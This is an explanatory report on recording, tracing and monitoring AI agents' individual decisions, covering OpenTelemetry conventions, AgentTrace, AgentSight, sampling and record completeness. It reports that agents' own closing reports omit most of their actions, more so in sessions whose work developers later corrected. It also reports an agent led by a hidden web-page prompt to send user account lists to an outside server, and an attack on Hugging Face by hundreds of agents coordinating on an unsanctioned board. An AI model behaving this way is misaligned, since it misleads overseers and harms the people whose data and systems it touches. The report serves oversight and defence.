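# Real-time tools for tracing and monitoring individual decisions of AI systems

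## What does it mean to trace one decision of an AI system?

Tracing a decision of an AI system means reconstructing what the system received, what it did at each step and what happened as a result, using records that software made while the system was running. The decision might be to pay a refund, refuse a loan or delete a file. People trace decisions to find out afterwards how they came about, or to catch them before they take effect. The field is young and combines tools engineers built for following requests through large computer systems with methods researchers built for studying neural networks. The two groups sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

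### The system and its decisions

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. It learns from data instead of following rules written by its developers. Whenever it makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its simple processing units (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, it computes a great many intermediate numbers, called activations. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic described these as a long list of numbers without a clear meaning.

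On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is an AI system in which a language model chooses actions over several steps and carries them out through software tools. A tool call is the model's request to run a piece of software, for example to look up an order or send a payment. The surrounding program runs the software and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. A run is everything the system does from receiving one request to finishing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, treats the ability to act on other systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

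What counts as one decision depends on the system. If a credit model takes an application and returns "refuse", that output is the decision. An agent makes dozens of choices in a run, most of them trivial, so the useful unit is an action that somebody could contest, together with whatever led to it. Some of what led to it may lie outside the run. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented trade. On day 1, a trading agent reads a doctored headline and notes in its memory that the chipmaker Nvidia has good prospects. Because of that belief, it orders 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. By day 9 the trade has lost money, and a review begins. A reviewer who opened only the day 5 run would find an order that looked sensible, but couldn't tell where the belief behind it came from.

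Ren and colleagues propose testing any set of records by whether a reviewer can use them alone to reconstruct a single decision, including its inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. None of the trading-agent studies they reviewed recorded everything this test requires.

### Logging, tracing, monitoring and explanation

Discussions of tracing often confuse four activities, which a worked example can separate. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) prints the records of a refund handled by several cooperating agents. At 10:21:03.112 a planning agent splits the job into a policy check, a call to the refund software and a verification. About a third of a second later, a policy agent finds the customer eligible for a refund of 1,299 on a defective product. This immediately triggers a warning because the policy agent's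 output doesn't use the expected field names. At 10:21:03.782 the refund software rejects the request because the field for the reason code is missing.

Logging records these events and their times. Tracing links the records by giving every entry from the run a shared identifier and noting which operation started which. The record of one operation is called a span, and the linked spans of a run form its trace. An engineer can use the trace to follow the rejected payment back to the policy agent, even though the error appeared elsewhere. Monitoring scores the activity and raises alerts. A monitor might be a rule that flags every rejected payment, or a second model that reads the run and rates how suspicious it looks. Explanation accounts for why the field names were wrong. In this example, someone had changed the format of the policy agent's output, but the log entries record only the effects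 of that change.

For a single decision, the narrow sense of "monitoring" matters, but the word often has a much wider meaning. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, applies it to any measurement of a system after deployment. Its six categories range from whether the system still works as intended to whether it promotes human flourishing.

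The distinctions matter because a good trace does not always expose a bad decision. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent handles expense claims. The trace shows it reading the receipt, classifying the expense, checking the policy and submitting the reimbursement, and every span completes successfully. But the agent has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and paid for it. Similarly, a medical scheduling agent cancels a patient's appointment before confirming a new one, then finds no free slot, yet every tool call returns a success code. Conventional alarms detect failed operations, so they would miss both errors. After reviewing 90 studies published since 2024, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* that a detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence.

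### Averages and single cases

Teams that run machine-learning models have mostly monitored overall measures, such as drift (a growing difference between the data a model receives in use and the data its developers built it on) and the share of wrong predictions. These measures help teams decide when a model is out of date. They don't help with a question from a participant in one of NIST's workshops, quoted by Rao and colleagues: "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?"

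Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 2% of applicants every month. The error rate is stable, so no alarm goes off, and an applicant who is wrongly refused learns nothing from it about her own case. Conversely, if the model refuses people from one district twice as often as equally creditworthy people elsewhere, the full trace of one refusal may look ordinary, and only a comparison of many cases will reveal the pattern. Calculating an error rate also requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and Rao and colleagues report that this information is often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment.

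### What "why did it do that?" can ask for

If an agent refunds a purchase that the shop's policy excludes, an engineer who asks why probably wants to know which step went wrong. The agent may have looked up the wrong order early in the run and then processed that order correctly. Failure attribution means finding the earliest step whose error caused the run to fail. The evidence for it is the trace, ideally with a replay in which someone corrects the suspect step and checks whether the outcome changes.

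The same question can be about the input, such as whether a sentence in the customer's message or an ambiguous paragraph in the policy led to the output. To find out, one can remove or reword parts of the text and see whether the output changes. The question can also be about training, such as which documents the model learned from when it came to treat "damaged in transit" as grounds for an automatic refund. A trace of the run can't show this, because the training happened long before. The most direct test would be to train the model again without a given document and compare the results. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so researchers have to rely on estimates for large models. Finally, a researcher may want to know which computation inside the network produced the output. That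 requires tools that read the activations or alter them during the run, as well as access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet usually lacks.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the last three questions into one notation. Given a model's output *f*(*x*) for an input *x*, attribution means assigning scores:

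- φ*ᵢ*(*x*) to each feature *i* of the input, such as a token;
- ψ*ⱼ*(*x*) to each training example *j*;
- γ*ₖ*(*x*) to each component *k* of the model, such as a neuron or a layer.

They argue that the three literatures grew up separately but use the same techniques. One is to perturb something and measure the change, another is to compute how sensitive the output is to small changes, and a third is to fit a simple linear model that imitates the complicated one. They seem right about the techniques, which means the methods also share weaknesses. For example, if either of two sentences in the customer's message would have been enough to trigger the refund, removing them one at a time changes nothing, so both score zero.

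Using the same technique to answer different questions does not make the answers interchangeable. For example, a high score for a sentence in the message does not show where the model learned to respond to such sentences.

"Attribution" has another meaning, which causes confusion. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes a source that supports an answer from a training source that strongly influenced the model to produce it. The link under a chatbot's answer is usually a supporting source, so the linked page may confirm the whole answer even if it played no part in producing it.

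### Where the tools came from

People in this field most often invoke the flight recorder as a model. According to DST's *Black box flight recorder*, a history from Australia's defence science agency, David Warren invented the device in 1953, after a series of unexplained crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. Australia's aviation authorities did not approve the 1957 demonstration model, but after another unexplained crash, at Mackay in 1960, a judge ordered recorders for all future Australian aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, new aircraft must now monitor at least 88 parameters, and investigators at this US safety board use the recordings, along with many other tools, to find the probable cause of an accident. In 2017 *The case for an ethical black box* proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent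 device that continuously records sensor readings and relevant internal states.

The technical methods for tracing AI decisions descend from tools for monitoring large distributed systems. By 2010 a single Google search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each maintained by a different team. An engineer who saw that searches had become slow might not know which service was at fault. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's solution, which was software that attaches an identifier to each request and passes it from machine to machine so that the records can later be joined into a tree. The paper already uses the terms "span" and "trace", which agent tools use today.

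Two of Dapper's design choices suited its purpose but are a poor fit for tracing AI decisions. First, Dapper kept only a fraction of the traces, because one request in thousands had proved enough for many common uses. A sample that small can help someone find a recurring slowdown, but it doesn't help a customer whose run was not kept. Second, to protect privacy, Dapper recorded the names of operations but not the data passing through them.

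A third origin is the monitoring of machine-learning models. By about 2008, software teams were settling on DevOps, which builds automated testing and monitoring into the whole life of a program. Rao and colleagues trace the later practice of MLOps, which does the same for models, back to DevOps.

### What AI changed

When an ordinary program refuses a refund after thirty days, it is following a rule that a programmer wrote, and anyone with the code can find that rule. The names of the operations it ran, together with the code, explain the decision almost fully. A language model has no such line of code, and its next action depends on the text in its context. A useful trace therefore has to include that text, along with any private information customers put there.

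The same input does not reliably give the same output. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. In an agent, one different word early on can lead to a different tool call and then to an entirely different run. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording system for agents, concludes that running an agent again is a new experiment rather than a reproduction of the old one.

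Ren and colleagues show that existing rules for trading systems assume that the logic behind a decision is written down, that the system's state is the firm's own book, which staff reconcile every day, and that a validated version will behave the same way until someone replaces it through a controlled process. But an agent's free-text rationale may misstate why it acted, and its memory can go wrong without triggering any risk control. If a vendor hosts the model, the vendor may update it, so the version in use may not be the one the firm validated.

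### Who uses the records, and how soon

"Real time" means something different to each group of users. A monitor meant to stop a payment has to return a result before the payment software runs, which leaves milliseconds or at most a few seconds. Engineers looking for a fault can wait a little longer. Dapper's designers wanted traces ready for analysis within a minute, and the typical delay was under 15 seconds, though about a quarter of the time the slowest 2% of traces could take many hours. Safety staff who review alerts by hand work in minutes or hours.

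An experiment by Wang and colleagues in *Agent System Operations* shows the harm that the delay can do. They gave an agent 32 small tasks, such as updating an order, ran each three times, and planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs. Without help, the agent reached the right final result in 25% of runs. Repair after the run ended raised this to 99%, but the share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50%, because repair could not undo what the agent had already done to the wrong order. When a detector could interrupt the run midway, that share rose to 87.5%. The detector caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms, probably partly because planted faults are easy to recognise.

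Compliance staff, auditors and financial supervisors mostly read the records later, and they need to rely on them without trusting the agent or the team that runs it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists what investigators may have to establish after something goes wrong, including which agents communicated, what a human approved, and whether anyone altered the record. Its example is the 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

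The people affected by a decision are usually the last to ask about it. Someone refused a loan may ask for the reason weeks later, and an answer within days would satisfy her. The trace must still be recorded while the system runs, because running her application again might give a different result.

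## How is a decision recorded while it happens?

Suppose a shop owes a customer $48 for a returned kettle, and an AI agent handles the request. The agent looks up the order, and the order software returns the total in cents, as 4800. The model misreads the figure as dollars, and the agent refunds $4,800. Whether anyone can find the mistake later depends on what the surrounding software recorded in those few seconds and how much of that record the operator kept.

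### From the start of an operation to the viewer

The code or probe that produces the records is called instrumentation. Just before the agent calls the order software, the instrumentation opens a span, records the time and assigns three identifiers. Every span in the run has the same trace identifier, but each has its own span identifier. The parent identifier is the span identifier of the operation that started this one, which here is the agent's run as a whole. The first span of a run has no parent and becomes the root of the tree.

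While the span is open, the instrumentation attaches attributes, which are named values such as the tool's name or the number of tokens the model read. If the operation calls another program, it must send the trace identifier and the current span identifier with the call, usually in a header of the web request. The receiving program opens its own span, copies the trace identifier and records the caller's span identifier as the parent. Engineers call this context propagation. If one program in the chain doesn't pass on the header, the next one starts a new trace, and the run is recorded as two unconnected trees.

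When the operation ends, the instrumentation records the end time and, if the operation failed, the type of error, then closes the span. An exporter sends closed spans in batches to a store, and a viewer reads them and draws the tree. Most tracing software exports a span only once it has closed, so an engineer watching a run live sees individual tool calls before the root span, which closes last. An operation that hangs may stay invisible until it times out.

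### A common vocabulary

The identifiers are enough to build a tree, but searching thousands of trees requires programs to use the same names for the same data. If one program records "prompt tokens" and another records the same count as "input tokens", nobody can total them without first matching the names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies formats and libraries for this kind of recording, publishes lists of agreed names called semantic conventions.

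Generative AI traces use three main types of span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define `invoke_agent`, which covers an agent's work on a request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the other two, which cover a call to a model (often named `chat`) and the running of a tool (`execute_tool`). In a typical trace, the agent span is the root, and the spans for model and tool calls are beneath it.

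A model-call span must record the kind of operation, the provider and, where available, the name of the requested model. The conventions recommend, but do not require, recording the model that answered, the token counts, the temperature (a setting for how much randomness goes into choosing tokens) and the reason the model stopped writing. Anyone reconstructing an old decision needs the name of the model that answered, because a program may request "gpt-4" and get its answer from "gpt-4-0613". The provider's name is a best guess, because many companies serve models through the same interface as OpenAI, and the instrumentation may not be able to tell them apart.

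Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, instrumentation should not capture instructions, messages or outputs unless the operator opts in, because they are often large and likely to contain personal data. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. Google's engineers made much the same choice for Dapper. An operator who wants the text can record it directly on the spans, which suits a test environment or a store that meets the applicable privacy rules. For production systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data, the conventions recommend keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and recording only a reference on the span.

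OpenTelemetry gives these conventions the status "Development", so names and structures may still change. Greptime (2026), a database company, reviewed the changes from version 1.37 to version 1.41. Version 1.41 split the agent span into one kind for remote agents and another for agents running in the same process, and added a span for whole workflows. In May 2026 Greptime found no public timetable for a stable version. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the conventions have since moved to their own repository, which TrueFoundry, a company that sells infrastructure for AI systems, describes as still in Development. Fngi (2026), a security practitioner, gave the same status on 8 October 2026 in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*.

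Instrumentation that was using version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old names until the operator switches it over, so one company can have both old and new names in use. Fngi warns that a dashboard filtering on one name may lose part of its data without any warning after a software update. A search for one customer's refund could likewise find nothing even though the trace is stored.

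### The refund, span by span

With content recording switched on, the kettle refund might leave the following trace. Times are in seconds from the start of the run.

| Span | Start–end | Tokens in / out | Recorded content |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund_assistant` | 0.00–5.93 | 3,977 / 155 | Customer asks for a refund on order 88213 |
| ↳ `chat example-model` | 0.03–1.62 | 1,240 / 46 | Model requests `get_order` for 88213 |
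| ↳ `execute_tool get_order` | 1.64–1.83 | – | Result: `total: 4800` |
| ↳ `chat example-model` | 1.85–3.98 | 1,322 / 71 | Model writes "The order total is $4,800" and requests `issue_refund` |
| ↳ `execute_tool issue_refund` | 4.00–4.61 | – | Arguments: `amount: 4800, currency: USD`; result: `status: success` |
| ↳ `chat example-model` | 4.63–5.90 | 1,415 / 38 | Model tells the customer that $4,800 is on its way |

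Under OpenTelemetry's default settings, the last column would be empty. The trace would still show a run of six spans that took just under six seconds, with no errors, but the refund amount wouldn't appear anywhere. The second model call took in 82 more tokens than the first. Of those, 46 were the model's own earlier output, so the other 36 were probably the order record. A reviewer could conclude from the token counts that the model had received the record, but couldn't tell what was in it.

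With the content, the reviewer can find the mistake in a minute. `get_order` returns 4800 without a unit and `issue_refund` receives it as dollars, so the misreading happened in the model call between them. The reviewer has to infer this from the text because the tree records only that the same agent run started both tools. It doesn't link the result of one to the arguments of the other. A shared tool-call identifier can link the model's refund request to the span that carried it out.

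The trace is consistent with several explanations for why the model read cents as dollars. The field was called `total`, with no unit, and the tool's description may not have mentioned cents. A reviewer could check the description if the trace included the tool definitions, but OpenTelemetry advises against recording those in full by default because of their size. The agent's instructions may also have contained an example in dollars, or the model may have seen far more prices in dollars than in cents during training. The sentence "The order total is $4,800" repeats the error without explaining it. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to change one thing, such as renaming the field `total_cents`, and rerun the case several times.

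### Recording from inside the agent's software

The most common way to produce such spans is to put the instrumentation in the same program as the agent. AgentTrace, a research system from the University of California, Berkeley, does this with wrappers. A wrapper is a function that takes the place of another function, runs the original, and makes a record before and after it runs.

When an agent starts up, AgentTrace (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) replaces each of the agent's public methods (the functions other code can call) with a wrapper that accepts the same inputs. On each call, the wrapper creates a span identifier and either reuses the existing trace identifier or creates a new one. It writes a "start" event with the method's name and a summary of the arguments, then runs the original method. If the method succeeds, the wrapper writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary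 of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper writes an "error" event and passes the error on so that the agent can handle it as usual.

AgentTrace sorts its records into three groups. Operational records cover method calls. Cognitive records, despite the name, hold only the text of prompts, replies and any reasoning or plans the model wrote out. Contextual records cover the agent's interactions with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file operations. AgentTrace collects the contextual records with OpenTelemetry code that modifies common software libraries while the program runs. In the kettle case, the call to `issue_refund` would be an operational record, the sentence about the order total a cognitive record, and the web request to the payment service a contextual record. All three would carry the same trace identifier.

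The wrappers can also change the behavior of the agent they record. If a model's reply contains a marked reasoning passage, AgentTrace removes the passage, logs it and passes only the cleaned answer to the rest of the program. An agent that relied on the passage in a later step would therefore behave differently when tracing is on.

The advantage of the "start" event over ordinary span export is that if the program crashes halfway through a refund, the local log already contains a record that the refund began. AlSayyad and colleagues also designed AgentTrace so that a recording failure never stops the agent. When AgentTrace can't reach the OpenTelemetry store, it falls back to a local file. Letting the agent continue is sensible for a shop that wants to keep serving customers, but the agent can then keep acting while its records go missing.

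AlSayyad and colleagues argue that the overhead is low because a successful call normally produces only two events, and events are exported in batches in the background. They are probably right, since a model call takes seconds, but they give no measurements.

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made parts, and use its callbacks instead of writing wrappers themselves. Callbacks are functions the framework runs whenever a model call or tool call begins or ends. Someone still has to write this instrumentation for every framework and update it when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that supporting each new framework takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work. The agents inspect a framework,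 propose a plan, write the instrumentation and check its output against the conventions, while engineers review the plan and the code.

Instrumentation inside the program is the best way to record the agent's own context, including the full prompt, the name of each tool and the exact arguments. It does not record what happens in other programs. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command is enough to escape it. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the trace may show a successful "execute script" call but not the files the script opened or the server it contacted.

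### Recording from outside

A gateway is a program that passes calls from agents to their tools. Because it runs outside the agents, it can record calls from agents built on any framework, and developers don't have to change their agents' code. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, the November 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, describes a system that uses a shared gateway to record which agent acted on whose behalf when agents delegate work to each other.

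For the kettle refund, a gateway would record both important numbers, the 4800 from the order software and the 4,800 dollars sent to the payment software. It would miss the agent's instructions and the model's sentence about the total, unless the calls to the model also went through it. It would also miss anything the agent did without going through it, such as running a local script. A gateway also adds some delay, because every call has to pass through it. The amount is hard to state in general, and the survey doesn't include overhead among its criteria for comparing logging systems.

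Probes in the operating system can record what the local script does. Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, pre-checked programs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. One set of probes attaches to the encryption library that the agent uses to talk to the model, and reads prompts before encryption and replies after decryption. Another set records when the agent or any program it launched starts a process, opens a file or makes a network connection.

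This gives AgentSight two streams, one of text and one of system events, which it has to match. It uses three clues:

- whether the process that acted descends from the agent's process;
- whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply from the model;
- whether a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in the action.

These clues make a connection likely, which is usually enough for an investigator to know where to look. Zheng and colleagues write that the clues together definitively establish cause and effect, but that seems too strong. An action shortly after a reply may have nothing to do with it, and a script may contact a server long after the time window has closed.

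In one test, Zheng and colleagues told an agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt got the agent to read the computer's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server, disguised as a step in the build. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model read the merged record and concluded that the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal. The researchers planted this single attack themselves, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often it would.

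Zheng and colleagues also measured how much AgentSight slows an agent down. They ran the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, the running time rose from 127.98 to 132.33 seconds (3.4%) for exploring a code repository, from 22.54 to 23.64 seconds (4.9%) for writing code, and from 92.40 to 92.72 seconds (0.4%) for compiling a repository. The average increase was 2.9%. An agent's running time varies between runs anyway, and Zheng and colleagues don't report by how much, so with three runs per condition the smaller differences could easily be chance. Still, the figures make a large slowdown on tasks like these unlikely.

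AgentSight would have captured the kettle conversation, including the misread total, but the system events would have added little because the payment went where the agent sent it. These probes are more useful when an agent's actions do not match its tool calls. They also require control over the machine, so a customer whose agent runs on a vendor's servers cannot use them.

OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF instrumentation on 30 October. The instrumentation traces running Linux programs without changes to their source code, starting with request rates, errors, delays and the dependencies between services. To know what an agent was trying to do, an operator also needs the text of the model calls.

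Wang and colleagues compared 16 studies of agent logging on ten yes-or-no criteria covering where a system records, what it keeps and how it captures the information. Most of the systems record from inside the agent's software. Only four record at an outside boundary, such as a gateway or the operating system, and only two of those also capture context from inside. This is a limitation, because a reviewer needs the inside record to see what the agent was asked to do and the outside record to see what happened on the machine.

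The survey also found that systems commonly keep inputs, results and timings, but fewer keep the model's stated reasoning, and few record what the agent had permission to do. For the kettle refund, a missing record of permissions could matter more than missing reasoning. Suppose the shop allows its agent to refund up to $100 without approval. OpenTelemetry's tool-call span has fields for the tool's name, arguments and result, but none for such a limit. A reviewer could see that the agent paid $4,800 without knowing whether it had exceeded its limit or nobody had set one.

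### Products

Most operators buy or download a tracing product. LangSmith, from the company behind the LangChain framework, is a typical one for language-model applications. The developer puts a wrapper around the code that calls the model and marks each function to record, and LangSmith turns the calls into a tree of spans. Wang and colleagues use LangSmith to show that such records are only partly structured. The tree, span types and model names follow a fixed format, but the questions, retrieved documents and replies are free text, which is much harder to search or compare automatically. Langfuse and Phoenix are similar, and operators can run both on their own servers.

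Other products began as monitoring tools for ordinary software and have added views for agents. Honeycomb groups an agent's spans into conversations and displays them on a timeline, provided the spans carry a conversation identifier. When a customer comes back the next day, the second visit is a new run with a new trace, and the identifier can link it to the first. It wouldn't connect the runs of the trading agent in the previous section unless they all belonged to the same conversation.

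OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates the Aspire Dashboard, a small, free viewer that a developer can run on a laptop. It draws the span tree and, if the trace includes content, displays the messages and tool calls as a chat instead of raw data.

Some agents come with tracing built in. According to OpenTelemetry, the coding assistant in Microsoft's VS Code produces full traces, while OpenAI's Codex exports log events and measurements. Claude Code also exports log events and measurements, and has traces in beta. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform in October, also in beta. Developers can use it to send traces of Claude-based agents to the OpenTelemetry tools they already have. Such exports matter most when the provider runs the agent, because customers can't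 wrap code or install probes on the provider's servers and so depend on the provider for what goes into the trace.

### Which traces to keep

A large operator may produce millions of traces a day, and traces with full text take up a lot of space. Many operators therefore use trace sampling, which means keeping some traces and discarding the rest.

The method that uses the fewest resources decides at the start of a run whether to record it. The first component picks runs at random, say one in a hundred, and passes its choice along with the identifiers so that every later component keeps or drops the same runs. Discarded spans never leave the machine. However, the choice is made before the outcome is known. OpenTelemetry recommends setting a few attributes when a model-call span opens so that samplers can use them: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and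 port. These are identical for a correct refund of $48 and a mistaken one of $4,800. At a rate of one in a hundred, there is a 99% chance that the kettle refund is not recorded.

The alternative is to decide after the run finishes. A collector holds all the run's spans until then and applies rules, which might keep every run that contains an error or takes longer than 30 seconds, plus 1% of the others. These rules are reasonable for finding software faults, but they'd almost certainly discard the kettle refund, which took six seconds and in which every step was reported as successful. A better rule would keep every run in which the agent called `issue_refund`. This works even without recorded content, because the span's name includes the tool's name. A rule based on the refund amount is harder, because the amount is in the tool arguments, which the default settings leave out, so the developer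 would have to record it separately.

Deciding at the end takes more resources, because every span has to reach the collector, all the spans of one run have to reach the same collector, and the collector needs enough memory to hold them. It also has to detect when a run is over. An ordinary web request finishes in seconds, but an agent may work for hours or wait overnight for a person's approval. If the collector stops waiting too soon, it evaluates the run before the refund has happened.

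If an operator has set up separate storage for prompts and outputs, OpenTelemetry recommends that the instrumentation call the storage software whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The text of the kettle conversation could then survive even if its trace were dropped. But the span normally holds the reference to the stored text, so unless the operator also files the text under an order number or a trace identifier, nobody will be able to find it when the shop notices that $4,752 is missing.

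## How complete is the record, and can it be altered?

A trace kept after sampling may still lack facts a reviewer needs, and the company that stores it may be able to change it. A record is complete if it holds everything needed to reconstruct the decision, and it has integrity if it hasn't changed since the software wrote it. Engineers have cheap, well-tested tools for integrity, but completeness is harder to establish because reviewers can't inspect missing entries.

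### What six trace formats preserve

*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) tested how much of a single decision a reviewer could recover from six common trace formats. The May 2026 pilot covers Amazon's Bedrock Agents, OpenAI's agent software, LangSmith, Anthropic's format for Claude's tool calls, OpenTelemetry's conventions, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. A program searched one example trace in each format for seven properties of the decision. Each property earned one point if the program could fill it in completely, half a point if the evidence was partial, and nothing otherwise. The completeness score is the total divided by seven.

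| Property | Bedrock | OpenAI | LangSmith | Claude | OpenTelemetry | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Policy applied | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Who was behind the run | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| What the agent was authorised to do | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Reasoning | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Action taken | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
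| State of the system afterwards | yes | yes | no | yes | no | partly |
| Completeness | 85.7% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

All six formats preserved the action, but none preserved the reasoning. The result for reasoning depends largely on how the term is defined. Solozobov uses it to mean the model's deliberation before it acted, which the pilot's rules treat as impossible to inspect in any of the formats, even though Bedrock's traces include steps that Amazon labels as reasoning.

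The scores are a poor guide to choosing a product. One person assigned them, using a single example per format. The examples were demonstrations with placeholder data that came with the testing software, so they may differ a lot from traces of working systems. Bedrock gets its point for policy only because its example includes a check that names "refund-policy-v3". An operator can add the missing items to an OpenTelemetry trace as extra attributes, but the low score does show that OpenTelemetry's conventions don't require them. This fits the kettle refund, where the trace had no field for the agent's refund limit.

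### Five elements of a decision

Ren and colleagues examined research on trading agents in a similar way. To apply their reconstruction test, they looked for five elements in each study:

- time-stamped inputs;
- the agent's stated reasoning;
- a link from each order to the intent behind it;
- the model's version and configuration;
- any human approval, override or referral.

No study recorded all five, and none recorded more than three. Alpha Arena, a public contest in which models traded cryptocurrency with real money, kept the inputs, the reasoning and the link from order to intent. Authority-Inference Separation, a design in which ordinary software must authorise every order the model proposes, kept that link, the approvals and the version of the policy in force. With records like Alpha Arena's, a reviewer of the invented Nvidia trade could find the reasons the agent gave on day 3 and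 the order it placed on day 5, but not the stored belief that connected them or the approval that released the order.

Ren and colleagues call these codes provisional. A single coder assigned them, often from summaries of the papers. The studies mostly cover prototypes, benchmarks and simulations, and a bank's own system may record more than these do.

Reasoning was among the items the trading studies recorded most often, but in the survey of agent logs by Wang and colleagues, reasoning and permissions were the items that logging systems kept least consistently. The difference probably comes from the kind of agent. A trading agent writes an investment thesis as part of its job, so its designers have a text to keep. A general logging system can take the inputs and results from any call, but it can record a rationale only if the agent writes one, and a permission only if somebody has linked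 it to the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a tool history without that link, which shows that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed it, or who could retract it.

Nobody can later recover information that the software didn't record during the run. Some tools will infer a plausible rationale from the recorded inputs and outputs, but as Wang and colleagues point out, the agent never produced that text. An investigator can use the inferred rationale as a hypothesis to test.

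### Ranking the evidence

Not everything in a record deserves the same trust. Ren and colleagues rank evidence about an agent in the way auditors rank evidence about a company, from weakest to strongest:

1. the agent's own account, including its reasoning and stated confidence;
2. internal records, such as logs of orders, tool calls and memory;
3. re-performance, which means running the decision again, with the same inputs or altered ones;
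4. inspection of the model's internals;
5. confirmation from outside, such as a broker's statement.

The Nvidia example shows why the outside record ranks highest. After its two orders, the agent's books show 3,000 shares. But the broker could fill only 800 of the 1,000 ordered on day 5, so the true holding is 2,800. A reviewer could not find the error from the agent's books alone. The order of the middle levels seems more debatable, since the result of a rerun is often easier to interpret than a reading of a model's internals.

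Good evidence supports putting the agent's own account last. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' closing reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Some omission is unavoidable, because the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report contained four claims. More worryingly, reports left out a larger share of actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's work. Session length might explain part of this, because longer sessions contain more actions to omit and more work to correct.

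The ranking also depends on who can edit the record. If an agent can rewrite its log, Ren and colleagues count the log as the agent's own account, however detailed it is.

### Where the gaps come from

The simplest cause is a setting. Under OpenTelemetry's defaults, as the kettle refund showed, the messages and amounts never enter the trace.

Redaction also makes the record less complete. An operator that does record content will usually want to remove passwords and personal data first, and software generally does this by matching patterns. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that looks for common formats of secrets and personal data. Pattern matching can miss an illness that a customer mentions in an ordinary sentence, and it can delete an order number that looks like a card number.

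How long to keep traces is a question of cost and privacy. A customer who receives $4,752 too much may not complain, so the shop might discover the error only when it closes its quarterly accounts. If its tracing store deletes everything after 30 days, the trace will be gone by then. Some laws set minimum retention periods, but keeping everything for years is also risky. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that detailed logs can expose private content, passwords and workers' activity to developers and auditors who don't need to see them. It recommends limiting what the logs are used for, who can access them and how long they are kept, and having a way to extract the minimum evidence needed for a dispute.

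Longer retention doesn't fix the gap in the Nvidia example, where the agent acted on a belief it had stored in an earlier run. Ren and colleagues found that none of the trading designs they reviewed records which later decisions relied on which belief. They propose linking every stored belief to the input it came from, and every order to the beliefs it used. A reviewer could then follow the links back from the loss to the doctored headline and forward to both share orders, and leave an unrelated bond trade alone.

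Vendors also change models without notice. If a reviewer reruns an old decision and gets a different answer, a trace that contains only the name of the model the program requested won't show whether the vendor has replaced the model or the random choice of tokens came out differently. One study in Ren and colleagues' survey reran agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs and found that frontier models were only 50% to 96% repeatable. Recording the exact version narrows down the explanations, but a reviewer still can't rerun a model that the vendor has withdrawn.

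Finally, recording software loses entries by itself. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes several ways this happens:

- Open Policy Agent, a program that many companies use to check requests against their rules, keeps its decision log in memory between uploads and discards the oldest entries when it reaches its limit.
- Another recorder drops events when it can't reach the central store.
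- A third system writes its audit entry only after it has returned the decision, so a crash at the wrong moment could leave an action with no entry.

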